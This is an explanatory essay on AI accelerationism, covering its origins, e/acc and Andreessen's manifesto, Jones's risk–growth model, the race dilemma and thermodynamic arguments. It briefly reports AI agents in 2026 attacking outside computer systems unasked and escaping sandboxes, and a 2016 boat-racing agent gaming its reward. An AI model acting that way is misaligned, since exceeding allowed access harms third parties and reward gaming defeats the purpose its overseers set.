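# Accelerationism, awe and the question of limits to AI capability

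## What are the three attitudes, and how do they differ?

Accelerationism is the view that societies should speed up technological and market change rather than restrain it. Its pro-AI version, effective accelerationism (e/acc), began on Twitter in 2022, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a related case in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) often join accelerationism to two other attitudes: awe at what AI systems can do, and the judgement that nothing in sight will stop them from becoming more capable. Accelerationism is a value judgement about how fast AI ought to advance. Awe is an emotion, which psychologists describe as a response to something vast that does not fit a person's existing understanding. The judgement about limits is an empirical claim, so evidence could in principle disprove it.

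Some people hold all three attitudes, because anyone who expects AI to become enormously capable and finds the prospect thrilling will tend to want it soon. Older forms of technological utopianism already combined prediction and desire, holding that technology could and should bring about an ideal society. But expecting AI to become enormously capable doesn't commit anyone to wanting it.

Commentators tend to sort opinion on AI into two camps, which leaves out people who doubt that AI will become very powerful. *Should we be afraid of AI?* (Ingram, 2025) contrasts "AI doomers", who believe that dangerous AGI is close, with the e/acc camp, who would press ahead because they believe very intelligent machines will solve humanity's problems. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.) Both camps expect very powerful AI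 but disagree about what to do about it.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to a related division, between researchers who study the social harms AI already causes and researchers who fear losing control of future systems. They list many questions on which people disagree, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether recent systems are a real step change, and how much anyone can influence the course of a technology. People's answers may correlate, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither camp.

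The word "optimist" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings here. In his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines technology optimists as people who think that humans can build AGI and that it might arrive soon. An optimist in this sense may dread the result, and Clark partly does. He writes "I do not see technical blockers in front of us", calls today's systems a "real and mysterious creature", and says that he is deeply afraid. He wants the public to force AI companies to disclose what they know, such as economic data for people anxious about jobs, but he doesn't ask for AI development to speed up or slow down. He also calls himself an optimist in the ordinary sense, meaning he is hopeful that developers will manage to make the systems safe.

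### Holding one attitude without the others

Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, does not expect AI progress to reach a limit soon, and he wants it to slow down. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when early research results persuaded him that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". He and a colleague stayed at the office trying to take this in, and were not thinking about products or test scores. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *RSI真的来了！* that he strongly expects progress to continue at its present speed until recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems better. But he also writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring (getting AI systems to act as people intend, and checking that they do) well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed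 for much longer" (quoted in Mint, *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate*). He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combines the same views. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he finds AI "advancing drastically faster" and asks the industry to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable. He therefore disagrees with accelerationists about how fast AI should advance, but largely not about where it should lead.

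Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, opposes the case for restraint and shows little awe. Forlini (2026) reports his lack of concern in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. When someone on X wrote that AI differs from every previous technology in its capacity to replace human agency, LeCun replied that people who present AI as "qualitatively different" are deluded or have an interest in magnifying their own work (Financial Express, *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’*).

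LeCun interprets recent accidents in the same way. In 2026 several AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own, attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei gives one such attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blames leaks in the sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test agents. He is an imperfect example of an accelerationist, because in these remarks he rejects the reasons for going slower but does not call for going faster. Still, a person can coherently want faster progress without feeling awe. A hospital manager, for example, may want a better scheduling program by Friday and feel no awe at it.

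A person can also doubt AI's power and fear its harms, as the linguist Emily Bender does. In a 2023 essay that Bristow and colleagues cite, she dismissed the fear of runaway AI and remarked that the elites who voice it are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first. Bristow and colleagues sketch the wider position as a stereotype and say they do not endorse it. People who hold it reject recent claims for AI as hype and worry about bias, inequality, the treatment of workers and the environment. Rejecting the hype is not quite the same as predicting that scaling (making models larger and training them with more data and compute) will stop producing gains. The worries apply whether or not scaling keeps working, because existing systems can already do harm, as when a biased hiring program harms applicants.

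Researchers who work on AI's present harms are easy to mistake for accelerationists, because both groups objected to the same open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The researchers criticized the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers while the industry was already doing damage, but they did not share the accelerationists' wish for speed.

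### What lies between a forecast and a pace

An accelerationist and Amodei could agree on every forecast of capability and still disagree about how fast to develop AI, because they could disagree about whether safeguards can keep up. If capability grows fast, the benefits arrive with it and the harms stay manageable at any speed, each month of delay means deaths that better medicine would have prevented. If safeguards take a certain time to build however fast the models improve, faster growth widens the gap between what the systems can do and what anyone can control. Amodei takes both arguments seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he wants a slower pace so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Settling the disagreement requires evidence about safeguards and a view on how to weigh delayed cures against possible disasters, which measurements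 of capability can't provide.

The forecast depends on a human decision, since Clark expects the technology to keep growing "as long as we give it the resources it needs". In *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte*, Key4biz complains that Pachocki's essay makes progress look almost like a natural law, so readers lose sight of who chose to accelerate, who finances it and who controls the infrastructure. That is a fair objection to the word "inevitable", but it doesn't settle whether the forecast is correct if the money is provided.

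### How developers build and use a model

Arguments about limits use a few technical terms. The first is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Builders count labour in a similar way, so ten people working for a day and one person working for ten days both count as ten days' work. Clark traces the present era to 2012, when a system for recognising pictures in the ImageNet collection beat its competitors by a wide margin, chiefly because its makers used more data and compute than anyone had before.

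A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, adjusts those numbers to improve the model's predictions. For a language model, the training program takes a passage of text, has the model predict the next word or word fragment, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the numbers to make the correct answer slightly more likely. It repeats this across an enormous amount of writing. A person can complete "the kettle has boiled, so I'll make the" with "tea" because she knows what kettles are for. Better prediction tends to require more knowledge of this sort, which is why such a repetitive exercise produces useful systems.

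Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well, much as children learn to ride a bicycle by wobbling and keeping what works. By Clark's account, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human player of the board game Go, had played for "thousands and thousands of years" of game time, which only large amounts of compute made possible. Clark also gives an example of how the method can go wrong. In 2016 he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an agent training on a boat-racing game. The boat never finished the race but circled in the middle of the course, crashing and catching fire, because repeatedly running over the same high-score barrel earned more points.

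Inference compute is the compute that a finished model uses while it works on a problem. An exam candidate will usually do better with an hour and plenty of rough paper than with two minutes, even though she has learned nothing new. The results that kept Pachocki at the office in 2023 concerned models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Longer reasoning uses more inference compute, so developers could now use additional compute after training as well as during it.

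Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is like a driving test. Passing shows that a learner coped with those streets on that day, but if every learner passed without a fault, the test could no longer separate good drivers from superb ones. Similarly, a model that gets full marks on a benchmark may be capable of much more than the benchmark can measure.

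Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, so a model stops being one when enough others surpass it, even if its own abilities have not changed.

### Four meanings of "no clear limits"

Of the three attitudes, only the judgement about limits can be tested directly, and only once its meaning is fixed. "No clear limits" can mean that no limit exists, that nobody knows of one, that AI systems have not reached one, or that none will bind within a stated number of years. For example, a ten-year-old girl who grew six centimetres last year has a limit to her height, and doctors know what causes it, though they cannot give the exact figure. She has not reached that limit, and it will not stop her growing before her next birthday. Her measured growth is good evidence for those last two claims, but it is not evidence that she will grow forever.

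The claim that AI capability has no limit covers every AI system that anyone could ever build, so no number of successes could establish it, though a sound argument from physics could refute it.

"Nobody knows of a limit" describes the state of knowledge, as does Clark's remark that he looked for technical blockers and saw none. How much weight such reports deserve depends on whether the people looking would recognise a limit if they were near one. According to 华尔街见闻, Pachocki concedes that OpenAI still lacks a satisfactory theory of how intelligence generalises, meaning how a system that has learned some tasks comes to manage others. An engineer who understands why a bridge stands can work out the load that would bring it down. AI developers mostly cannot make the equivalent calculation, so their failure to see a barrier is weaker evidence than it would be in a mature branch of engineering.

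Evidence can support the claim that AI has not reached a limit much more firmly, since that claim concerns only the past and the present. If this year's models can do things that last year's could not, last year's models were not at the limit. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years, models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Such evidence covers only the skills that someone has measured, and one skill may level off while another improves. It also doesn't show whether progress will continue next year. Growth along an S-curve looks exponential before it levels off, so early data fit both curves almost equally well. Children often grow fastest shortly before their growth begins to slow, so even accelerating progress is weak evidence that a slowdown is far off.

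The claim that no limit will bind within a given number of years is a forecast, and evidence can make it more or less probable. It can be checked only if it includes a date, a named capability and an assumption about spending. A limit can be known and still not bind, just as the size of a full fuel tank does not matter on a drive across town. Pachocki's expectation about recursive self-improvement is a forecast, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary that borrows the essay's title, reads him as placing that stage a few years away. Amodei's judgement, in Semafor's summary, that AI will soon be "better than humans at essentially everything" is also a forecast. Pachocki relies partly on internal results that outsiders cannot inspect, and both men work for companies that gain when investors believe in rapid progress. LeCun's charge of vested interest therefore has some force,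 but both men use the forecast to argue for going slower, which weakens the charge.

All four meanings concern capability, and someone who sees no limit to capability may still expect firm limits on AI's effects on the world. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, Clark predicts economic growth of 3 to 5 per cent, against the 20 to 30 per cent that some enthusiasts expect, partly because digital change is slow to affect the physical world.

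## Where does AI accelerationism come from, and does its case for speed hold up?

Accelerationism began on the revolutionary left. In 1848 Karl Marx said in a speech that he favoured free trade because it would sharpen the conflict between workers and owners and so bring revolution sooner. The French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari developed a similar idea in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). They argued that markets dissolve inherited ties and roles, a process they called deterritorialization, and then turn what remains into goods for sale. They asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push further in its direction, and suggested that deterritorialization had not yet gone far enough.

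In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of staff and students at the University of Warwick. Land and the group kept the idea that capitalism dissolves everything settled, but dropped the hope that it would free anyone. They expected capitalism to end in a singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence that would surpass and eliminate humanity. According to *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, Benjamin Noys first used the name "accelerationism" in a 2010 book criticizing this line of thought.

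Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek then reclaimed the word for the left in their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, published on the website Critical Legal Thinking in 2013. They wrote that Land "confuses speed with acceleration". In their view, capitalism moves fast but only in profitable directions, so it produces slightly better gadgets instead of space travel or the three-hour working day that the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930. They shared Land's enthusiasm for technology but not his faith in markets. They wanted to take over capitalism's infrastructure and run it through economic planning, and they insisted that technology would never be enough without political action.

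Effective accelerationism brought the market back into accelerationist thought. Four pseudonymous authors launched it in a newsletter in May 2022, and that July one of them, "Beff Jezos", set out its doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. (Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.) The *Notes* credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and keep his indifference to whether intelligence lives in human bodies. Land foresaw the disintegration of the human species, but Beff foresees a growing civilisation that spreads to the stars, and he supports this hope with an argument from thermodynamics.

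Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 made accelerationism friendlier to humans. He envisions a future with 50 billion people, some of them on other planets, in which machines do not replace humans. He took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land. He believes this machine of markets and innovation "spirals continuously upward" (Fortune, 2023).

A month later Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded with *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed that delaying technology is very harmful but denied that the pursuit of profit leads it in good directions. His alternative, d/acc, would speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and that spread power widely. (The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.) Violent far-right groups also call themselves accelerationists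 because they hope to hasten the collapse of society, but they have no part in this debate.

### Does competition adapt better than control?

Beff's main argument against regulation is that many competitors trying different things will find good uses for a technology sooner than a central authority could. He supports this with Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which he states as a rule that any population's average fitness changes in proportion to its variance in fitness.

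The statistician Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem is narrower. Fitness here means how fast a type multiplies. Fisher claimed that natural selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes and so passes reliably to offspring. The theorem covers only the change that selection causes while the environment stays fixed. Average fitness can still fall if the environment worsens, for instance because every rival has improved too.

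A town of 100 cafés, whose new branches are exact copies, illustrates the theorem. Fifty cafés are of a type that multiplies by 1.1 each year and fifty are of a type that multiplies by 1.3, so the average growth factor is 1.2. Each type is 0.1 away from that average, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. After a year there are 55 slow-growing cafés and 65 fast-growing ones, and their average growth factor is (55 × 1.1 + 65 × 1.3) ÷ 120, or about 1.2083. The rise of about 0.0083 equals the variance divided by the original average, which is the form the theorem takes for growth in yearly steps. If the two types had multiplied by 1.0 and 1.4 instead, the variance would have been 0.04 and the average would have risen four times as much.

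Beff is right that variety speeds up adaptation, but selection also reduces variety. After twenty years, about 97 per cent of the cafés are the fast-growing type, so hardly any variance remains and improvement nearly stops until somebody invents a new kind of café. If anything, then, Fisher's theorem is a reason to keep experiments going. A market that ends in monopoly removes variety as surely as a planner does, so an accelerationist who relied on the theorem would have grounds to support competition law.

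A more serious problem is that markets favour businesses that grow fast, even when they do less good. Suppose each slow-growing café brings the town 10 units of benefit a year, while each fast-growing one brings only 7 because it saves money by tipping its waste into the river. As the fast-growing cafés spread, the average growth rate climbs every year, but the average benefit falls from 8.5 towards 7. Buterin gives real cases of the same kind. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and the air in many cities is cleaner because people decided to clean it. He adds that solar panels became cheap after decades of worry about the climate had led engineers to work on them and governments to fund the research.

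In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) take the objection further. They find e/acc's "blind faith in markets" more worrying than its faith in technology, and they would replace the pursuit of economic growth with caps on resource use and common ownership of AI. In the café example, though, a fine for polluting the river would be enough to realign growth with welfare.

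Accelerationists can reply that somebody has to set the fine, and that regulators are bad at it. In the *Notes*, Beff argues that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, that information decays as it passes up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top damages everything below. Some of the evidence for this comes from Buterin, who is not opposed to rules. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he recalls that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. He also discusses SB-1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for AI models costing over $100 million to train. He had defended the bill against the charge that it threatened open-source software, but he came to think it was too closely tied to the technology of its day, because the Chinese company DeepSeek soon afterwards trained a model of nearly the best quality for about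 $6 million.

The reply works where mistakes are small enough to learn from. When a bad café closes, its owner loses money and other café owners learn something. But nobody is left to learn from a mistake that destroys the whole population, and people who want AI to slow down fear a mistake of that size. Beff answers that higher forms of intelligence will have an evolutionary advantage, so nobody need fear that unconscious machines will win. He gives no evidence that consciousness brings an advantage. Even if he is right, the winners may not include humans. Beff can accept that, since he calls himself a post-humanist, but most people would want to know whether they and their children will survive. His argument is therefore a good reason to leave most uses of AI to the market, but it offers little guidance on the few that could end in catastrophe.

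### What does delay cost?

Andreessen's manifesto makes a bolder claim, which 404 Media quotes in full, that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Buterin accepts a milder version. He points to the enormous rise in life expectancy over the last century, which continued through two world wars, and complains that medical regulators notice the few people killed by failed experiments more readily than the many who die waiting for treatment. Fortune's commentary on the manifesto raised the objection that AI might also end lives.

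To compare the two sets of lives, someone has to put them on the same scale. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to do so in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). His simplest model has a planner who decides for everyone, and who can run AI for T years and then switch it off for good. While AI runs, the average person's consumption grows at a rate g, and every year carries the same risk, δ, that AI kills everybody. After the switch-off the risk disappears and consumption stays level. The planner chooses T to make this quantity as large as possible:

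e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first part is the probability that humanity survives the T years. The second is the wellbeing, u, that people get from consumption that started at c₀ and grew for T years. Running AI for one more year adds wellbeing worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one extra unit of consumption. It also puts δ × u(c) at risk, because people who die lose all their wellbeing. The planner should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when

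u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. It rises as people grow richer, because people who already own everything they need would rather live longer than buy more.

Suppose AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year at a risk of 1 per cent a year. The right side is then 10, so the planner starts AI and keeps it running until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, a case called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

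| Value of γ | Years the planner runs AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction by then | Highest single risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | Any risk short of certainty |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4% | 7.7% |

The last column applies the same measures of wellbeing to a single gamble, in which the safe choice is to stay at today's level of consumption forever. If ordinary growth continued without AI, the safe choice would be better, and the column's figures in the second and third rows would be lower. When γ is above 1, wellbeing from consumption has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth can't compensate for a large chance of death.

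Jones's results surprised him, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where he teaches. A planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for riches. That could count as an argument for speed, but it could equally count as a reason to doubt that log utility describes what people want. The result also depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the right side of the equation falls to 5, below the value of a year of life today. The planner then never starts AI, whatever the value of γ, whereas at 1 per cent a planner with log utility runs it for forty years.

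Nobody can measure the risk nearly that precisely. O'Neill and colleagues cite a survey in which about two thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, while 38 per cent put the chance of catastrophes such as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. A single risk of 10 per cent falls between the last two figures in the table, so a planner would take the gamble if γ were 2 and refuse it if γ were 3.

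### Lives on both sides of the account

An accelerationist can fairly answer that growth brings better medicine as well as more consumer goods. Jones also considers this case, and the result changes a great deal. Years of life gained can now be weighed against years lost, so the declining value of consumption matters much less. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and left consumption unchanged, a planner who cared only about the total number of years would accept a risk of up to 50%.

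*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this reasoning furthest. Nick Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear that AI could destroy humanity, so even his partial support helps accelerationists. He compares superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ageing and death. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe were as high as 97 per cent. The figure can be this high because the possible gain in lifespan is so large. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, even a 3 per cent chance of survival gives them 42 years on average.

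Bostrom does not recommend taking such a risk. His fuller models account for progress in safety research, people's discounting of the distant future, and the declining value of extra years. In many of them, the best course is to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before using it fully. He also adopts a person-affecting stance, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that a final judgement would have to weigh other important considerations. The mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as a case for accelerationism, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

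One weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient agrees to her own operation, and only she dies if it fails. Launching superintelligence would risk everyone's life, including that of a healthy child who could expect to live another eighty years and never agreed to the risk. The comparison also assumes there is no other treatment. Ordinary medical research, or AI built only for medicine, might lengthen lives with far less danger, and slowing the most powerful general systems need not slow either of them. Fortune's commentary made a similar point in questioning whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine.

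Jones's simple model leaves out the main reason people give for delay, that time could make AI safer. It assumes the same risk every year, so waiting achieves nothing. Houlden, an economist writing for the Effective Altruism Forum, published an extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* in which a pause can be the best choice. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had distorted those results; after correcting it, he found that some pause is best in certain cases. Jones himself takes up the value of making AI safer in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), starting from what the United States effectively spent to reduce deaths during the Covid pandemic.

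A rough calculation shows how much a delay would need to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lose 60 million lives, but the delay would save more living people than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of more than 0.075 points would be enough. The required reduction is smaller still if future generations are counted.

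A delay that nobody uses to improve safety fails this test however high the risk is, because the danger remains when the year ends. Andreessen is right that slowing AI could cause deaths, but he mistakenly leaves out the deaths it could prevent. Whether a particular slowdown would be worthwhile depends on how much safer AI would be by the end of it, which he doesn't estimate in his manifesto.

### Will rivals wait?

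Even people who would prefer a slower pace may believe that slowing down would leave them behind. Buterin argues that unless a single power controls the world, whoever cheats most successfully on an agreement to slow down will get ahead. Game theorists study such situations by listing what each side gains from every combination of choices. In the table below, two countries each decide whether to hold back or race. Country A's payoff comes first, and q is the probability that a race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

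| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A holds back** | 6, 6 | 2 × (1 − q), 10 × (1 − q) |
| **Country A races** | 10 × (1 − q), 2 × (1 − q) | 4 × (1 − q), 4 × (1 − q) |

First suppose that racing is safe, so that q is zero. If B holds back, A gets 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the situation that the race argument describes.

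Suppose that a race has an even chance of ending in catastrophe. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 6 by holding back, so A prefers to hold back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back, so A prefers to race. Each country therefore wants to do whatever the other does. With these numbers, holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back once q, the chance of catastrophe, passes 40 per cent. The race argument therefore assumes that a country would gain by racing even against a rival that had truly stopped. Someone who thinks the winner would probably lose control of what it had built has no reason to accept that assumption.

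Accelerationists can answer that no country knows whether its rival has stopped. This is the strongest part of their argument, and it holds even when a race is dangerous. If a race has an even chance of ending in catastrophe, country A should hold back only if it thinks country B is more likely than not to do the same. A government that suspects its rival of running secret laboratories will therefore race, and a rival with the same suspicion will race too.

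Better information can remove that suspicion. Buterin cites nuclear non-proliferation as a case where restraint has worked so far, though he doubts that any policy of slowing technology can work forever. He also describes how manufacturers could make cheating harder by building a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, which would keep running only if three international bodies approved it every week. The approvals would cover all such hardware or none of it, so no country could quietly exempt its own machines. He would use this power only if rules on legal liability proved too weak, and he would use it to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Nobody has built such a system on that scale, and he admits that governments usually exempt their own armed forces, where he thinks the greatest danger lies, from safety rules.

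The race argument also supports less than its users sometimes want. In the table, both countries do worse when both race than when both hold back, even if racing is perfectly safe. A country that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason not to fall behind, but it has just as strong a reason to seek an agreement that both sides can check. It has no reason to welcome the race, so the argument fits badly with Beff's view that competition is good in itself.

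### Does the movement serve investors?

Critics of accelerationism often point out who funds it. Andreessen is a founder and general partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The firm published his manifesto on its website, and Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) promoted it on the firm's podcast. 404 Media reads the "we" in the manifesto's "We believe" as the firm. Verdon founded Extropic, which designs computer hardware for AI. After the 2024 US election, investors welcomed the prospect of lighter rules on technology mergers, and Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism in his comments on the result. All of these people stand to gain if governments don't regulate AI.

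In an answer quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, the manifesto cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of the economic value it creates, so nearly all the benefit goes to everyone else. Nordhaus's figure is an average over past American innovations, and AI may turn out differently if a few companies come to control it. Even if the figure holds, 2 per cent of $10 trillion is $200 billion, which is enough to influence anyone's judgement. The answer also ignores losses. An investor can lose no more money than she put in, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, so a gamble can be worth taking for her even when it is bad for nearly everyone else.

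Accelerationists make the same charge against their opponents. Andreessen's manifesto attacks regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to keep out new competitors, and large AI companies that call for regulation could benefit from it. Self-interest on either side is a good reason to distrust claims that outsiders can't check, such as a company's private estimate of how dangerous its next model is. It matters much less for arguments like Fisher's theorem or the race table, which readers can work through themselves.

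## Does physics favour ever-growing intelligence, and what limits does it set?

Beneath Beff's economic argument lies one from physics, in which people who speed up AI are following the "will of the universe". Written out as premises, Beff's reasoning is roughly this:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
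2. Living things capture free energy, and intelligence helps them find more of it. Companies and markets do the same on a larger scale.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with more intelligence and bigger civilisations.
4. People should help this process along.

Free energy is energy that can still do useful work, such as the energy in petrol. A car turns this energy into motion, and then its brakes and air resistance turn the motion into heat, which slightly warms the surroundings. Physicists call this process dissipation. It raises entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many arrangements of atoms would look the same from outside.

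The first premise comes from Jeremy England, a physicist who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He called the tendency dissipative adaptation.

### The Crooks relation and what England's group built on it

England started from a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Crooks compared the probability of a sequence of microscopic events with the probability of the same sequence running backwards, like a film in reverse:

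P(forward) ÷ P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat that the forward sequence releases into its surroundings, T is their temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, close to the energy of a molecule's random motion. If a molecule releases 5 kT of heat when it changes shape, the change is about 148 (e⁵) times more likely than its reverse.

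For everyday objects, the odds against a process reversing itself are enormous. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong forum essay that examines the e/acc argument in detail, uses the example of a billiard shot. A 170-gram ball rolling at 2 metres per second carries 0.34 joules, which friction turns into heat in the cloth. That energy is about 8 × 10¹⁹ times kT, so the odds against the cloth returning it and the shot reversing are e to that power.

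Experiments have confirmed the Crooks relation, but it compares the probability of a path only with that of its own reverse. Beff's argument requires comparing different futures. A path can be much more likely than its reverse and still be less likely than another path from the same starting point. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) gives this as a reason why dissipative adaptation remains controversial.

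Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, tried to close the gap. They considered a system that starts in state I while an outside force does work on it, and that might end in state II or state III. Their result, in slightly simplified notation, is:

ln[P(I→II) ÷ P(I→III)] = −Δ ln⟨p_f/p_bz⟩ + ln[R(II→I) ÷ R(III→I)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

If the right side is positive, II is the likelier outcome. Each Δ stands for the value for II minus the value for III.

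| Term | What it measures | Which outcome it favours |
|---|---|---|
| −Δ ln⟨p_f/p_bz⟩ | How far the final arrangement of particles (p_f) is from thermal equilibrium (p_bz) | The one nearer equilibrium |
| ln[R(II→I) ÷ R(III→I)] | The chance of returning to the start by the usual route in reverse | The one from which return is easier |
| ΔΨ | The average work dissipated on the way, in units of kT | The one that dissipates more |
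| −ΔΦ | How much that dissipation varies between runs | The one that dissipates more consistently |

The return term makes an outcome more likely when it is easier to undo. This looks odd, but a low barrier speeds up both the change and its reversal.

Only ΔΨ expresses Beff's first premise. Perunov and colleagues illustrate it with a particle in the middle of three dips in a row. An outside force makes the left-hand dip and the barrier between it and the particle rise and fall together. Jumps to the left usually happen when that barrier is low. The left-hand dip is then low too, so the particle lands deeper and releases the energy difference as heat. If the barriers are 10 kT high on average, a jump left is 148 times likelier than a jump right when the left barrier is lowest, and about 27 times likelier over the whole cycle.

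Perunov and colleagues designed this example so that the return term would cancel out, but in general it doesn't. Suppose reaching outcome A releases 10 kT of heat and reaching outcome B releases only 2 kT, but A lies behind a high barrier, so the chance of retracing the route is e⁻²⁰ from A and e⁻⁵ from B. Multiplying each chance by e^(Q/kT) gives forward probabilities of e⁻¹⁰ for A and e⁻³ for B. B is about 1,100 times more likely than A, although it releases only a fifth as much heat.

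Beff writes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, but that is true only when the other terms are equal. In a draft paper, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) argued for "a general tendency" towards self-organisation through dissipation. In the published version, they added that the idea of driven systems moving towards whatever dissipates more heat is "too simple to be true in general".

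The tendency may still be real in some systems. Perunov and colleagues report a simulation in which a mixture of toy chemicals came to resonate at the frequency of the force driving it. They also cite an experiment in which silver particles, assembling under laser light, appeared to become tuned to its colour. A letter in the journal Inference expresses hope for the theory but notes that direct tests of dissipative adaptation have yet to appear.

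### Does dissipation favour life?

Only heat released while a structure forms counts in the equation. Once a system settles into a steady routine, as with a power station that runs unchanged for forty years, its dissipation and the correction for variation cancel exactly, so Ψ − Φ is zero however much energy it burns. A structure may also lose its ability to absorb energy as it forms. Perunov and colleagues mention a wine glass that resonates with a song until it shatters, after which the shards hardly resonate. So the result does not guarantee that energy use will keep rising.

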